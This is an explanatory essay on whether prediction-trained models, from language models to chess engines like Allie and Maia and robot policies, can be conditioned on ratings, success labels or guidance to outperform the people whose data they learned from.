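# Can a predictor of flawed humans be conditioned to act better than its sources?

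## What would it mean for a predictor to act better than its sources?

Many machine-learning systems learn by prediction. Engineers collect a large record of behaviour, such as web pages or chess games, and train a model to give high probability to whatever came next, such as the next word or move. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin their training this way. A model trained this way is a *predictor*, and the people and programs whose behaviour was recorded are its *sources*. A predictor can also act when a user supplies the start of a text or game and software draws a continuation from the model's probabilities to use as an answer or a move.

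The sources vary in skill. Specialists and people who are guessing both write web pages, and masters and beginners play on the same chess sites. This suggests an easy way to improve the predictor's output, by telling it what sort of source to expect. Someone might put a high rating at the start of a chess game, or begin a prompt by saying that an expert wrote the answer. Supplying this information is called *conditioning*, and the rating or statement is the *conditioning signal*. How much conditioning can achieve depends on what the model learns from prediction training.

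### Matching the frequencies

For each item in the training data, the model gets a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, called the *cross-entropy loss*. Suppose the same yes-or-no question appears thousands of times and 62% of the answers in the data are right. A model that puts probability p on the right answer has an average loss of −0.62 log p − 0.38 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.62. Putting more than 0.62 on the right answer raises the loss, because the loss measures how well the model predicts what people write, including the 38% of answers that are wrong.

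Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the point in general form. Let k experts each have their own probabilities fᵢ(y | x) for giving response y in situation x, and let each be equally likely to have supplied any given response. With unlimited data and a free choice of function, the model with the lowest loss is the plain average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If a reward measures the quality of each response, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert. The proof is correct, but it depends on two assumptions that often fail: that every expert is equally likely to appear in every situation, and that the model samples its responses with exactly the probabilities it learned.

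### Careful and careless writers

Suppose careful writers, who are right 90% of the time, produced 30% of a body of text, and careless writers, who are right 50% of the time, produced the rest. A model that has learned this mixture but has no information about the current writer will be right 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62% of the time. If a user could specify with complete reliability that the writer is careful, accuracy would rise to 90%, but no higher, because a faithful prediction of careful writers includes their mistakes.

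The user may not need to say anything. If one writer produced the whole document, the earlier statements are evidence about who that writer is. With separate statements independent of one another, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives these figures:

| Statements so far | Probability that the writer is careful | Chance that the next statement is right |
|---|---|---|
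| none | 30% | 62.0% |
| 1 right | 44% | 67.4% |
| 3 right | 71% | 78.6% |
| 5 right | 89% | 85.6% |
| 10 right | 99% | 89.7% |
| 1 wrong | 8% | 53.2% |

A predictor with low loss has to behave this way, because a model that stayed at 62% throughout would predict both kinds of document badly. The model reproduces the mixture over the data as a whole, but in a particular context it can do much better or worse. The last row shows the drawback of the same mechanism, where a single early mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

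### Three standards of "better"

"Better than its sources" can mean at least three things, and the example separates them.

The lowest standard is the average source, which is 62% here. The average weights each writer by how much text they contributed, so a careless writer who wrote a lot lowers it more than one who wrote little. Conditioning on "careful" exceeds this standard by 28 points.

The next standard is the best source, which scores 90% in this example. Perfect conditioning matches that score. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for models that do strictly better than their best expert.

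The third and highest standard is the best single performance in the data, whoever produced it. If each article contains ten statements, a careful writer who gets each one right 90% of the time produces a flawless article about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A model that wrote flawless articles every time would be far more consistent than any writer it learned from, but none of its articles would be better than the thousands of flawless ones already in the data. To pass the third standard, it would have to do something that no source did even once, such as proving a theorem that nobody in the data had proved. The effect that Zhang and colleagues study removes errors, and they say it gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

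### Working out who is writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested on a small scale whether real networks infer their source from context. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents by three types of author. Type A authors state propositions from one set, type B authors state propositions from another, and type O authors draw on both sets, even where the two contradict each other. No document named its author. He trained a small neural network to predict the text and then sampled new documents from it. About 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O, close to the equal thirds in the training data. The network reproduced the mixture of authors, including the incoherent ones, and most individual documents kept to one point of view.

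A simple linear classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through a document, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of type A documents, it produced type A text 89% of the time. He also describes a larger experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in that network indicated whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing the unit at an extreme value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. Toy authors and product reviews are easy cases, and Andreas acknowledges that language models infer an author's state much less cleanly in ordinary text.

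This sort of inference can make a model more accurate than its best source, because it drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to respond in every situation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weight 1/k with g(i | x), the probability that expert i is the one responding in situation x. For example, lawyers comment on law more often than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on a test that draws equally on both fields. If each wrote nine tenths of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time in both. It scores 16 points higher than either source without a label or special prompt.

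Suppose the model learns from two experts, a and b. Let r be an expert's expected reward in a situation, and g the expert's share of the writing about it. The model's average reward equals the midpoint of the two experts' averages plus half the expected value of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b). Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both experts only if that expected value is positive. In fact, it must exceed the gap between the experts' own averages. This means people have to write more about what they know. If the ill-informed write the most, the model's average falls below the midpoint.

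### Competence and honesty

The careful writer in the example is more accurate, which shows competence but not necessarily honesty. Andreas models an author as someone with beliefs and desires who forms an intention and then writes. In this model, competence is how well the author's beliefs fit the world or their actions serve their goal, while honesty is whether their writing fits their beliefs. A salesman who knows a car's faults and hides them is competent and dishonest, and a sincere beginner is the reverse. A signal that selects for expertise may therefore not select for honesty, and in some kinds of text could even select against it, though this problem doesn't arise in chess because moves aren't assertions.

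A predictor may give a false answer because it hasn't learned the right one, or because it is accurately predicting someone who would be wrong. Andreas had a 2022 OpenAI model continue a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then explained why this was incorrect. The model had the right physics available in both cases. If the second prompt had called for Pat's own words, the most likely continuation would presumably have been the mistake alone.

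### Ratings, returns and prompts

Researchers have tried conditioning in games, control tasks and language, using different terms in each. In games, the usual conditioning signal is a rating. An *Elo rating* estimates playing strength from results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win. The chess site Lichess uses Glicko-2, which is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

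In control tasks, such as steering a robot or playing a video game, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one recorded run of situations, actions and rewards, and its *return* is its total reward. *Behaviour cloning* means learning a policy by predicting the recorded actions, without using the rewards. *Offline reinforcement learning* means trying to learn a better policy than the recorded one from the recordings alone. One way to try this is to train a predictor on trajectories labelled with their returns, then condition it on a high return.

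Language models take their signals as text. A *control token* is a special symbol that developers attach to training documents to mark quality or origin, and that a user can supply again later. A *persona prompt* is an instruction telling the model what kind of speaker to be, and it requires no preparation of the data. *Temperature* changes how the software chooses among the model's possible outputs, without adding information about the source. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. At lower temperatures, it picks the most probable option more often, which can cancel out scattered errors much as a majority vote does.

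### Two opposed intuitions

Many people's first thought is that an imitator cannot do better than what it imitates. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the case for this view. It accepts that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but argues that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. New theorems and discoveries lie outside existing human data, and an imitator also inherits its teachers' mistakes. The paper suggests that a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such errors by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and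 then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward.

AI has since gone well past the human record. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists, among other results, a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. But today's leading models learn by reinforcement as well as prediction, so these results cannot show how far prediction alone would have gone. Silver and Sutton could cite them as support for their view.

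The contrary intuition is that predicting people can take more ability than being one of them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gives the example of a list in which each line shows the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section records what happened, while a predictor has to anticipate it. Predicting exactly which mistake a person will make also takes more ability than making it.

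Critics in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post replied that the difficulty of a training task does not show what a model of limited size will learn from it, and Yudkowsky himself expects no GPT to factor large numbers. That objection is fair, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the prediction loss keeps rewarding ability after a model reaches the human level. Human data therefore set no ceiling in principle, though how capable a particular model becomes has to be determined by experiment.

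The two sides are partly talking about different things, one about what a predictor can work out and the other about what it will do. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 blog post, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. To predict the next line well (the patient "spikes a fever"), a model has to form something like a theory of the disease. It could then forecast the illness better than any of the doctors when asked to continue a case history, because the disease determines the next line. But if it is asked to continue a doctor's written prognosis, it should produce the doctor's guess. Adding that the doctor is excellent gets an excellent doctor's guess, which is still worse than the forecast the model could have made.

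## What does conditioning on success do to a prediction?

In the last section's example, the user asked for a kind of source, the careful writer. A user can also ask for a result, such as a won game, without specifying who achieved it. If the developer labels each recorded attempt with its outcome, the model can predict what people did in the attempts that succeeded.

Bayes' rule determines what an ideal predictor does with this request. Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the sources take action a in situation s. Among the successful attempts, the probability is

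π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Conditioning on success multiplies the predicted probability of each action by the sources' success rate after taking that action, divided by their overall success rate from the same situation. Actions with above-average success rates become more likely, and those with below-average rates become less likely. An action that no source ever took has probability zero, and conditioning leaves it at zero.

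### A single decision

Suppose the sources face one choice. They take a good action 20% of the time, and it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise they take a bad action, which succeeds 30% of the time. Overall they succeed 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the probability of the good action to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.42, or about 43%. A model that takes the good action with that probability succeeds about 56% of the time.

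A model that copies the choices in the successful attempts succeeds only 56% of the time, because it can't copy the luck that went with them. People took the bad action so often that it accounts for more than half of those successes.

Conditioning on success improves on the average source, but whether the model's 56% success rate also beats the best sources depends on how the good choices were spread among them. If every source took the good action a fifth of the time, each succeeded 42% of the time, and the conditioned model does better than all of them. If instead a fifth of the sources always took it and the others never did, the best sources succeeded 90% of the time, far more often than the model. The model behaves the same way in both cases because the pooled data for this one decision are identical.

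### How much the choice matters

Write Q for an action's chance of success. The conditioned model picks each action in proportion to π₀ × Q, so its success rate is the average of Q² divided by the average of Q, with both averages taken over the sources' choices. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

gain in success rate = variance of Q / average of Q

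In the example, dividing the variance of 0.0576 by the average of 0.42 gives a gain of 0.137, which raises the success rate from 42% to 56%. If all the actions work equally well, or if the sources always do the same thing, the variance is zero and so is the gain.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which conditioning on success barely helps. One option succeeds 49.5% of the time, the other 50.5%, and the sources choose between them at random. Conditioning raises the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 50.5%, and the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. With enough data, anyone could identify the better option and always choose it, which would succeed 50.5% of the time. Conditioning achieves only 1% of that improvement.

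The formula also limits how much conditioning can raise an action's probability. No action succeeds more than 100% of the time, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / P(success). If the sources succeed half the time, conditioning can at most double an action's probability. If one player in a thousand finds a brilliant move, the conditioned model plays it at most once in five hundred games.

### A cautious kind of optimisation

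Developers use this technique under several names. Some fine-tune a language model on its own answers that passed a check, and others train robots on their successful runs. Russo worked out which optimisation problem the technique solves.

The answer uses a measure of how far a new policy π has moved from the original, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

Dividing by π₀(a) means that putting weight on actions the sources rarely took adds a lot to the chi-squared distance, while dropping a common action adds little. Russo proves that success conditioning gives the largest first-order improvement of any policy within a certain chi-squared distance of the original. "First-order" means that the calculation values each changed decision as if the original policy made every decision before and after it. Russo defines the *action-influence* in a situation as the variance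 of Q divided by the square of its average. The permitted distance is the average action-influence over the situations that occur in successful attempts, so the developer does not choose it.

In any single situation, three quantities are exactly equal: the action-influence, the chi-squared distance that the policy moves, and the first-order gain as a fraction of the original success rate. In the 20% example, all three are about 0.327. A developer can therefore estimate the gain by comparing the original and conditioned models' probabilities on recorded successes, without running the new model or labelling anything more. If the two models are nearly the same, the improvement will be small.

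Small gains can compound over a long task. Suppose a task succeeds only if ten decisions like the one in the example all succeed. The sources complete it about 0.02% of the time. The conditioned model completes it about 0.3% of the time, some seventeen times as often, but still nearly always fails.

Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success from any situation, which is why he describes the method as conservative. When it disappoints, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. A system that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest can be badly wrong about an action that the data barely cover. Success conditioning changes the probability of such actions very little. Under a fixed chi-squared limit, an action's probability can rise from δ to only about √δ. Under one version of the more common Kullback–Leibler limit, it can rise to about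 1/log(1/δ). Ignoring constants, the probability of an action that the sources took once in ten thousand times could rise to roughly 1% under the first limit and 11% under the second.

The guarantee holds only if success is a yes-or-no event, is possible from every situation, and is what the user actually wants. The description of the situation must also contain everything the sources' choices depended on, which may mean the whole history when several people produced the data.

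The guarantee also applies to the exact conditional probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. In tasks where actions have predictable results, including writing text, Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction loss added up over a whole attempt. An excess of 0.02, which is only 0.00002 per word in a thousand-word answer, allows an error of ten percentage points. The bound is a worst case, but within it a network could fit the data well and still lose most of a 14-point gain.

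In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that methods that label recordings with the outcomes they reached, then imitate the recordings, do not necessarily improve the policy. A simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

Conditioning on success can make a policy worse, as in this invented example. A robot turns left 95% of the time when sent to the left door and right 95% of the time when sent to the right door. The floor is slippery, so turning left leads to the left door 60% of the time, and turning right leads there 40% of the time. Half of the pooled recordings contain a left turn. Conditioning on arrival at the left door raises the share of left turns to 60%, which is better than the pool but much worse than the 95% the robot managed when told to go there.

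### Repeating the conditioning or raising its power

If one round of conditioning changes the model's behavior too little, a developer can run another. The conditioned model makes new attempts, someone labels the results, and the developer conditions on success again. In the 20% example, the good action starts at odds of 1 to 4. It succeeds three times as often as the bad one, so each round triples the odds. Two rounds raise its probability to 69%.

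The developer can also get there in one step by raising the success term to a power w:

π_w(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a)^w

At w = 0 this is the original policy, and at w = 1 it is ordinary conditioning. For a single decision, w = 2 gives exactly the result of two rounds.

| Rounds, or power w | Probability of the good action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 1 | 43% | 56% |
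| 2 | 69% | 72% |
| 3 | 87% | 82% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% |

The success rate approaches 90% but cannot exceed it, because no available action does better. Lowering the temperature would instead reduce the success rate, because the bad action is more probable. A temperature of 0.5 would cut the probability of the good action from 20% to about 6%.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds of success conditioning converge to the best policy that uses only actions the sources sometimes took. For a single decision, convergence is fast unless the best two actions are nearly equal. They are nearly equal in Russo's example, and it takes 110 rounds to raise the probability of the better option to 90%. For longer tasks, Brun and Sun bound the number of rounds by a power of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining shortfall, and the exponent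 can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each later reward counts for a tenth less than the one before) and an initial best action worth at least half the maximum in every situation, their formula gives an exponent of about 98. They say that typical cases may converge faster, so the bound is a poor guide to how long the process takes.

In tasks with several steps, repeating the conditioning is no longer equivalent to raising the power. Suppose a player first chooses between a safe opening, which wins half the time, and a sharp one, which leads to the 20% decision above. The sources pick each opening half the time. They win only 42% of games with the sharp opening, so a higher power makes the model choose it less often. The model's success rate rises from 46% at w = 0 to about 62% at w = 4, then falls back towards 50% as the model comes to choose the safe opening almost every time.

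Repeated rounds give a different result from the power, which only multiplies the old evidence about how the sources fared. Each round measures the openings again, using the improved model's play afterwards. After the first round, the sharp opening wins 56% of the time and starts to become more common. Overall success reaches 81% after five rounds and 89% after ten.

That new evidence also takes the method beyond pure prediction of its original sources. Success conditioning is reinforcement learning when a developer repeatedly takes only one small training step on the successes before collecting fresh attempts. Russo shows that each of these steps points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm.

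### Guidance in experiments

Raising the power at the moment of use is known as *guidance*, and it comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Developers train one network to do this both with and without a label. At each step, software takes the difference between the labelled and unlabelled predictions and multiplies it by w. In terms of probabilities, the aim is

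log π_w = log π₀ + w (log π₊ − log π₀) + constant

which is the power formula again, because π₊/π₀ is proportional to the chance of success. The developer can change w without retraining.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robot control. It proves that, with exact probabilities, every w ≥ 0 gives a policy at least as good as the original. The theorem does not imply that w = 3 beats w = 1, and the two openings above show why larger values do not always help.

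In the main test, simulated robots had to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks. The label was a state that the robot later reached in the recording, so conditioning meant predicting the actions that led there. Across 24 tasks, the average success rate was about 3% for a model that wasn't given the goal, 17% for plain conditioning (w = 1) and 22% at w = 3. The increase from 3% to 17% is so large mainly because the label tells the robot where to go.

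The stronger guidance did better than plain conditioning on 17 of the 24 tasks, worse on three and the same on four. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The largest gains were from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on moving a cube using camera images. On the hardest puzzles, every version scored zero. Performance generally rose as Frans and colleagues increased w, but on some tasks it fell again past a certain point. They suggest that the policy had moved too far from the data.

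O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*, used guidance to recover behaviour from unlabelled recordings. The recordings came from a simulated four-legged robot following random speed commands, which they hid from the model. They scored each stretch of movement by how closely it matched a chosen speed, then guided the model towards the highest score. With the best setting of w and either of the two better sampling methods, the guided model scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on a speed-tracking measure, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for a model that received the true commands. The target speeds were the fastest in the data for each direction, so guidance had found good examples of behaviour the recordings already contained.

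### Where strong guidance breaks

In a second set of experiments, Frans and colleagues estimated each action's value and labelled it as above or below average. The chance of the good label is then either 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so in theory w should have made no difference. Yet they found that changing w could still improve performance.

One possible explanation, from work on diffusion models, is that guidance does not sample from the powered distribution. In *What does guidance do?* (2024), Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues trace the problem to noise. The combined prediction would be right for a finished sample, but it is wrong for the noisy, half-finished samples to which the software applies it. They analyse two classes that do not overlap, so here too the powered distribution is the same for every w. Yet as w grows, the samples crowd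 towards the edge of the chosen class furthest from the other class. For a robot, that would mean choosing actions as unlike the bad ones as possible, which may often help but is not what the reweighting formula prescribes.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that strong guidance can carry samples outside the data. The sampling process moves past the edge of the data and then returns. The network had little training data in that region, and if w is large enough, even a very small error in the wrong place can prevent the return. The rule that conditioning invents no action therefore fails for strongly guided diffusion models. A chess model does not have this problem, because it gives a probability for every legal move and software can apply the power exactly.

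The difficulty also arises in models that fill in hidden symbols instead of removing continuous noise. In the worked example in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the samples differ from the powered distribution at every positive guidance strength beyond plain conditioning. The paper notes that practitioners usually get the best results from a small positive strength.

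Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, identify another cause. The unlabelled prediction is often much cruder than the labelled one, so the difference between them partly reflects this gap in quality rather than the meaning of the label. They model the labelled distribution as several clusters and the unlabelled one as a single blob. Guidance then exaggerates the features of each cluster and pulls samples towards one typical point, although only to a limited degree. In their one-dimensional example, with clusters centred at 3 and −3, their formula puts the peaks just beyond 8 and −8 when the guidance strength is 3. They found both effects in large image models.

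*π*0.6* (2025), by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls real robot arms from camera images and written instructions. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The developers use its predictions to label each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and when they run the robot, they give the model the positive label. Here too, high guidance weights could push the arm's movements to extremes and make it move aggressively. The developers adjusted how good an action had to be to earn the positive label instead of relying on a large w, and by default they ran the model with plain conditioning.

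The developers improved the robot further over repeated rounds. In each round, the robot practised, people labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake, and the developers retrained both networks on everything collected so far. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Some of the improvement came from the human corrections, which the developers always marked as positive and which could show the robot actions it had not tried. The developers compared the method with other versions of the model and other training methods, so the results are not evidence that the robot outperformed the people who had demonstrated the tasks.

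## Do game models play as well as the rating they are given?

A chess rating describes the player, unlike the success label in the last section, which described how an attempt ended. Ratings are convenient for testing because the same scale can measure the model afterwards. If a model predicted 2500-rated players perfectly, sampling its moves at temperature 1 would produce 2500-rated play, including the blunders those players make. If the model plays worse, some of its predictions are wrong.

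The best-tested models play at roughly the rating they are given when that rating is at beginner or club level. Against opponents rated above 2400 on Lichess, they fall hundreds of points short unless software also searches ahead. They seem to fall short mostly because they lack calculation, which a higher rating setting does not provide.

### How the rating gets into the model

The first Maia, a 2020 project to predict human chess moves, had no rating input. Its developers trained nine networks, each on Lichess games from players in one rating band, and named them Maia-1100 to Maia-1900. A user who wanted a stronger opponent picked a different network.

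Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one, whose design Jiao, Eilender and colleagues describe in *Playing Dumb* (2026). It sorts ratings into 11 categories. The lowest is below 1100 and the highest is 2000 and above, so a user can't ask for 2500 in particular. Each category has a *skill embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training, which changes how the network relates the features of the board to one another. The network receives one category for the player to move and another for the opponent.

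Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, took a different approach with a model called Allie. They trained it on 91 million games, treating each game as a sequence of moves in the way that a language model treats a text. Two vectors at the start of the sequence give the players' ratings. A separate symbol for every possible rating would have had too few games behind it, and the model would have had no indication that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same. So Allie learns only two vectors, a weak one that stands for 500 and a strong one that stands for 3000, and blends them for a rating k:

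e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

The vector for a 2500-rated player is one fifth weak and four fifths strong. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses the same method with endpoints at 0 and 5000, so 2500 is an equal blend. Nobody is rated 5000, and although the formula accepts ratings above the human range, the model has not necessarily learned how to use them.

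Developers usually judge these models by how often their most probable move is the one the person played. On a shared test of 884,049 positions, the nearest Maia network matched 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and the largest Maia-3 57.1%. Some of that improvement comes from information about earlier moves, which Maia and Maia-2 don't receive. No model could reach 100%, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

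A model's match rate is a weak measure of its playing strength, because a move that differs from the human's may be equally good or may lose the queen.

### Allie's games against people

To measure strength directly, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues put Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against four versions of Allie and the Maia networks. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves.

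The simplest version set Allie's rating to the opponent's and sampled each move from the model's probabilities. A second, greedy version kept the rating at 2500 and always played the most probable move. The other two versions added search. The table gives each system's performance rating, the rating that would explain its results against a group of opponents. The last column shows the average gap between the system's performance and its opponents' ratings across the whole range.

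| System | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampled | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, greedy, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Sampled Allie was roughly an even match for players rated below 2100, so the rating setting worked as intended in that range. Against players rated above 2400, it scored only 11%, no better than Maia, whose strongest network was trained on games by players rated around 1900. Raising the setting to 2500 therefore gave Allie no measurable advantage over Maia against these stronger players.

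The greedy version of Allie removes improbable moves, which include many careless mistakes. Against 2500-rated players, it performed 124 points better than the sampled version but still 240 points below the rating it was set to, and it lost three quarters of its games against players above 2400. Choosing the most probable move can improve a model much more when all its training games came from weak players. It is unfair to criticize greedy Allie for its large average gap, because it was not meant to lower its play to match beginners.

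These figures are imprecise because the games are divided among five systems and eight 200-point bands, which leaves an average of fewer than 200 games for each combination. The margin of error is therefore around 50 points either way for an even match, and more for a lopsided one. The difference between 2260 and 2318 could easily be chance, but the sampled version's shortfall of more than 350 points is too large to be explained that way.

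Search made up the difference. Besides its move probabilities, Allie predicts who will win and how long a person would think before moving. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out possible continuations one at a time. At each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average predicted result after move a, P(a) is the probability that the network gives the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. At first the search follows moves that people are likely to play. As it collects predictions, it shifts towards moves with better predicted results.

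The fixed version made 50 tries before every move. The adaptive version also averaged 50, but made more when the network predicted that a person would think for longer. That change alone raised performance against 2500-rated players from 2318 to 2528.

Allie learned its move probabilities, its predictions of the winner and its thinking times entirely from human games. The games therefore contained enough information for play at the 2500 level, but the network could not turn it into good moves in one step. Search differs from conditioning because it picks moves by their predicted results, not by how likely a strong player is to choose them. With search, Allie matched its opponents at the top of the range but did not clearly beat them.

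### Why strong players are harder to equal

Strong players are not harder to predict on average. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) found that its model's accuracy generally rose with the ratings of both players. When models play below the rating they are given, the cause seems to be a small number of serious mistakes. In the trial, the versions of Allie without search sometimes gave away pieces in ways that strong players do not.

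A small error rate is enough to make a model play below the rating it is given. Suppose a model plays exactly like a 2500-rated player, except that one move in a hundred is a blunder that loses the game. In a game of 40 moves, the chance of at least one such blunder is 33%. The model's score against real 2500-rated players drops from 50% to about 33%, a loss of about 120 rating points. Yet its average prediction loss might hardly change, because 99% of its moves are as good as theirs.

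*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) investigated what is missing from the predictions. Carlson trained a small second network to adjust the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves in each position. For players rated 2800 or more, Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human, also evaluated the 16 moves by search, and the second network used its scores to help predict what a person would play. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, only positions from the slower "rapid" games had these scores.

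For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the second network lowered the prediction loss by only about half a percent. Nearly all of those positions came from blitz games and so had no engine scores. With the scores, the reduction was 4% for players between 2800 and 2900, 12% between 2900 and 3000, and 22% above 3000. The last figure falls to 18% if only blitz games count, which is a fairer comparison because Maia-3 trained on blitz. Carlson concludes that Maia-3's rating input becomes unreliable above about 2600.

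More games by strong players did not solve the problem. Carlson trained two copies of the second network on the same games by players above 2800, one with the engine's scores and one without. The copy without the scores improved on Maia-3 by only half a percent. The copy with them had a lower prediction loss than the copy without them, by about 2% for players between 2800 and 2900 and almost 10% above 3000. The scores helped most where Maia-3's top move failed for tactical reasons and the human player had avoided it. Even above 3000, the move the person played was among Maia-3's top 16 candidates in 99.7% of positions, but the network could not check which candidates worked.

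Carlson measured prediction, not playing strength, so the study does not show that calculation accounts for all of Allie's shortfall. But its results fit the trial well, because search helped in both cases and helped more at higher ratings.

The study also found that many of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess are computer programs or accounts that the site has flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts supplied 12% to 42% of Carlson's unfiltered data at ratings from 2800 to 2900, and 76% to 98% above 3000. Carlson removed them. A model trained without that step and set to a rating of 3000 would mostly be predicting chess engines.

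#### The same pattern in Go

Training a network only to predict expert moves has produced strong Go play. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games until it predicted 55% of expert moves. That equalled the accuracy of a 6-dan player, a strong grade on the Go scale. Without search, the network beat the older program GnuGo in 97% of games and matched a leading search program that simulated two million positions per move. Both opponents were programs, so the results don't show whether the network played as well as the professionals it had learned from.

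KataGo, a leading Go program, has a network that predicts human moves for a given rank and, for professionals, a given year. Carlson used it to repeat the chess experiment. Search evidence made almost no difference to the prediction loss for amateurs (−0.12% at 5 to 6 dan and +0.04% at 7 dan and above), but lowered it by about 2% for professionals.

The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and 2025. The earlier games predate the spread of strong Go programs, so the search was not simply detecting moves that professionals had memorised from computers. However, the professional models learned from only about 40,000 decisions, and the experiment did not test whether the rank-conditioned network plays at the rank it is set to.

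### When the opening moves imply a weak player

A chess model can infer a player's strength without being given a rating, as the first section's predictor inferred whether a writer was careful. Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024) describes a language model trained to predict the next character in the written moves of Lichess games. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, so the model was estimating skill from the moves.

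Karvonen then started games with 20 random moves. The larger of two models, with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had beaten the weakest setting of Stockfish in 70% of normal games. It won only 17% of the games that started with random moves. The model may have been unable to handle unfamiliar positions. Alternatively, it may have predicted bad moves because people who open with random moves are usually bad at chess. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the players in the random games as weak, which supports the second explanation.

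To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players, then subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players to get a "high skill" vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state while it plays has an effect like raising a rating setting, without retraining, and subtracting it has an effect like lowering the setting.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
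|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
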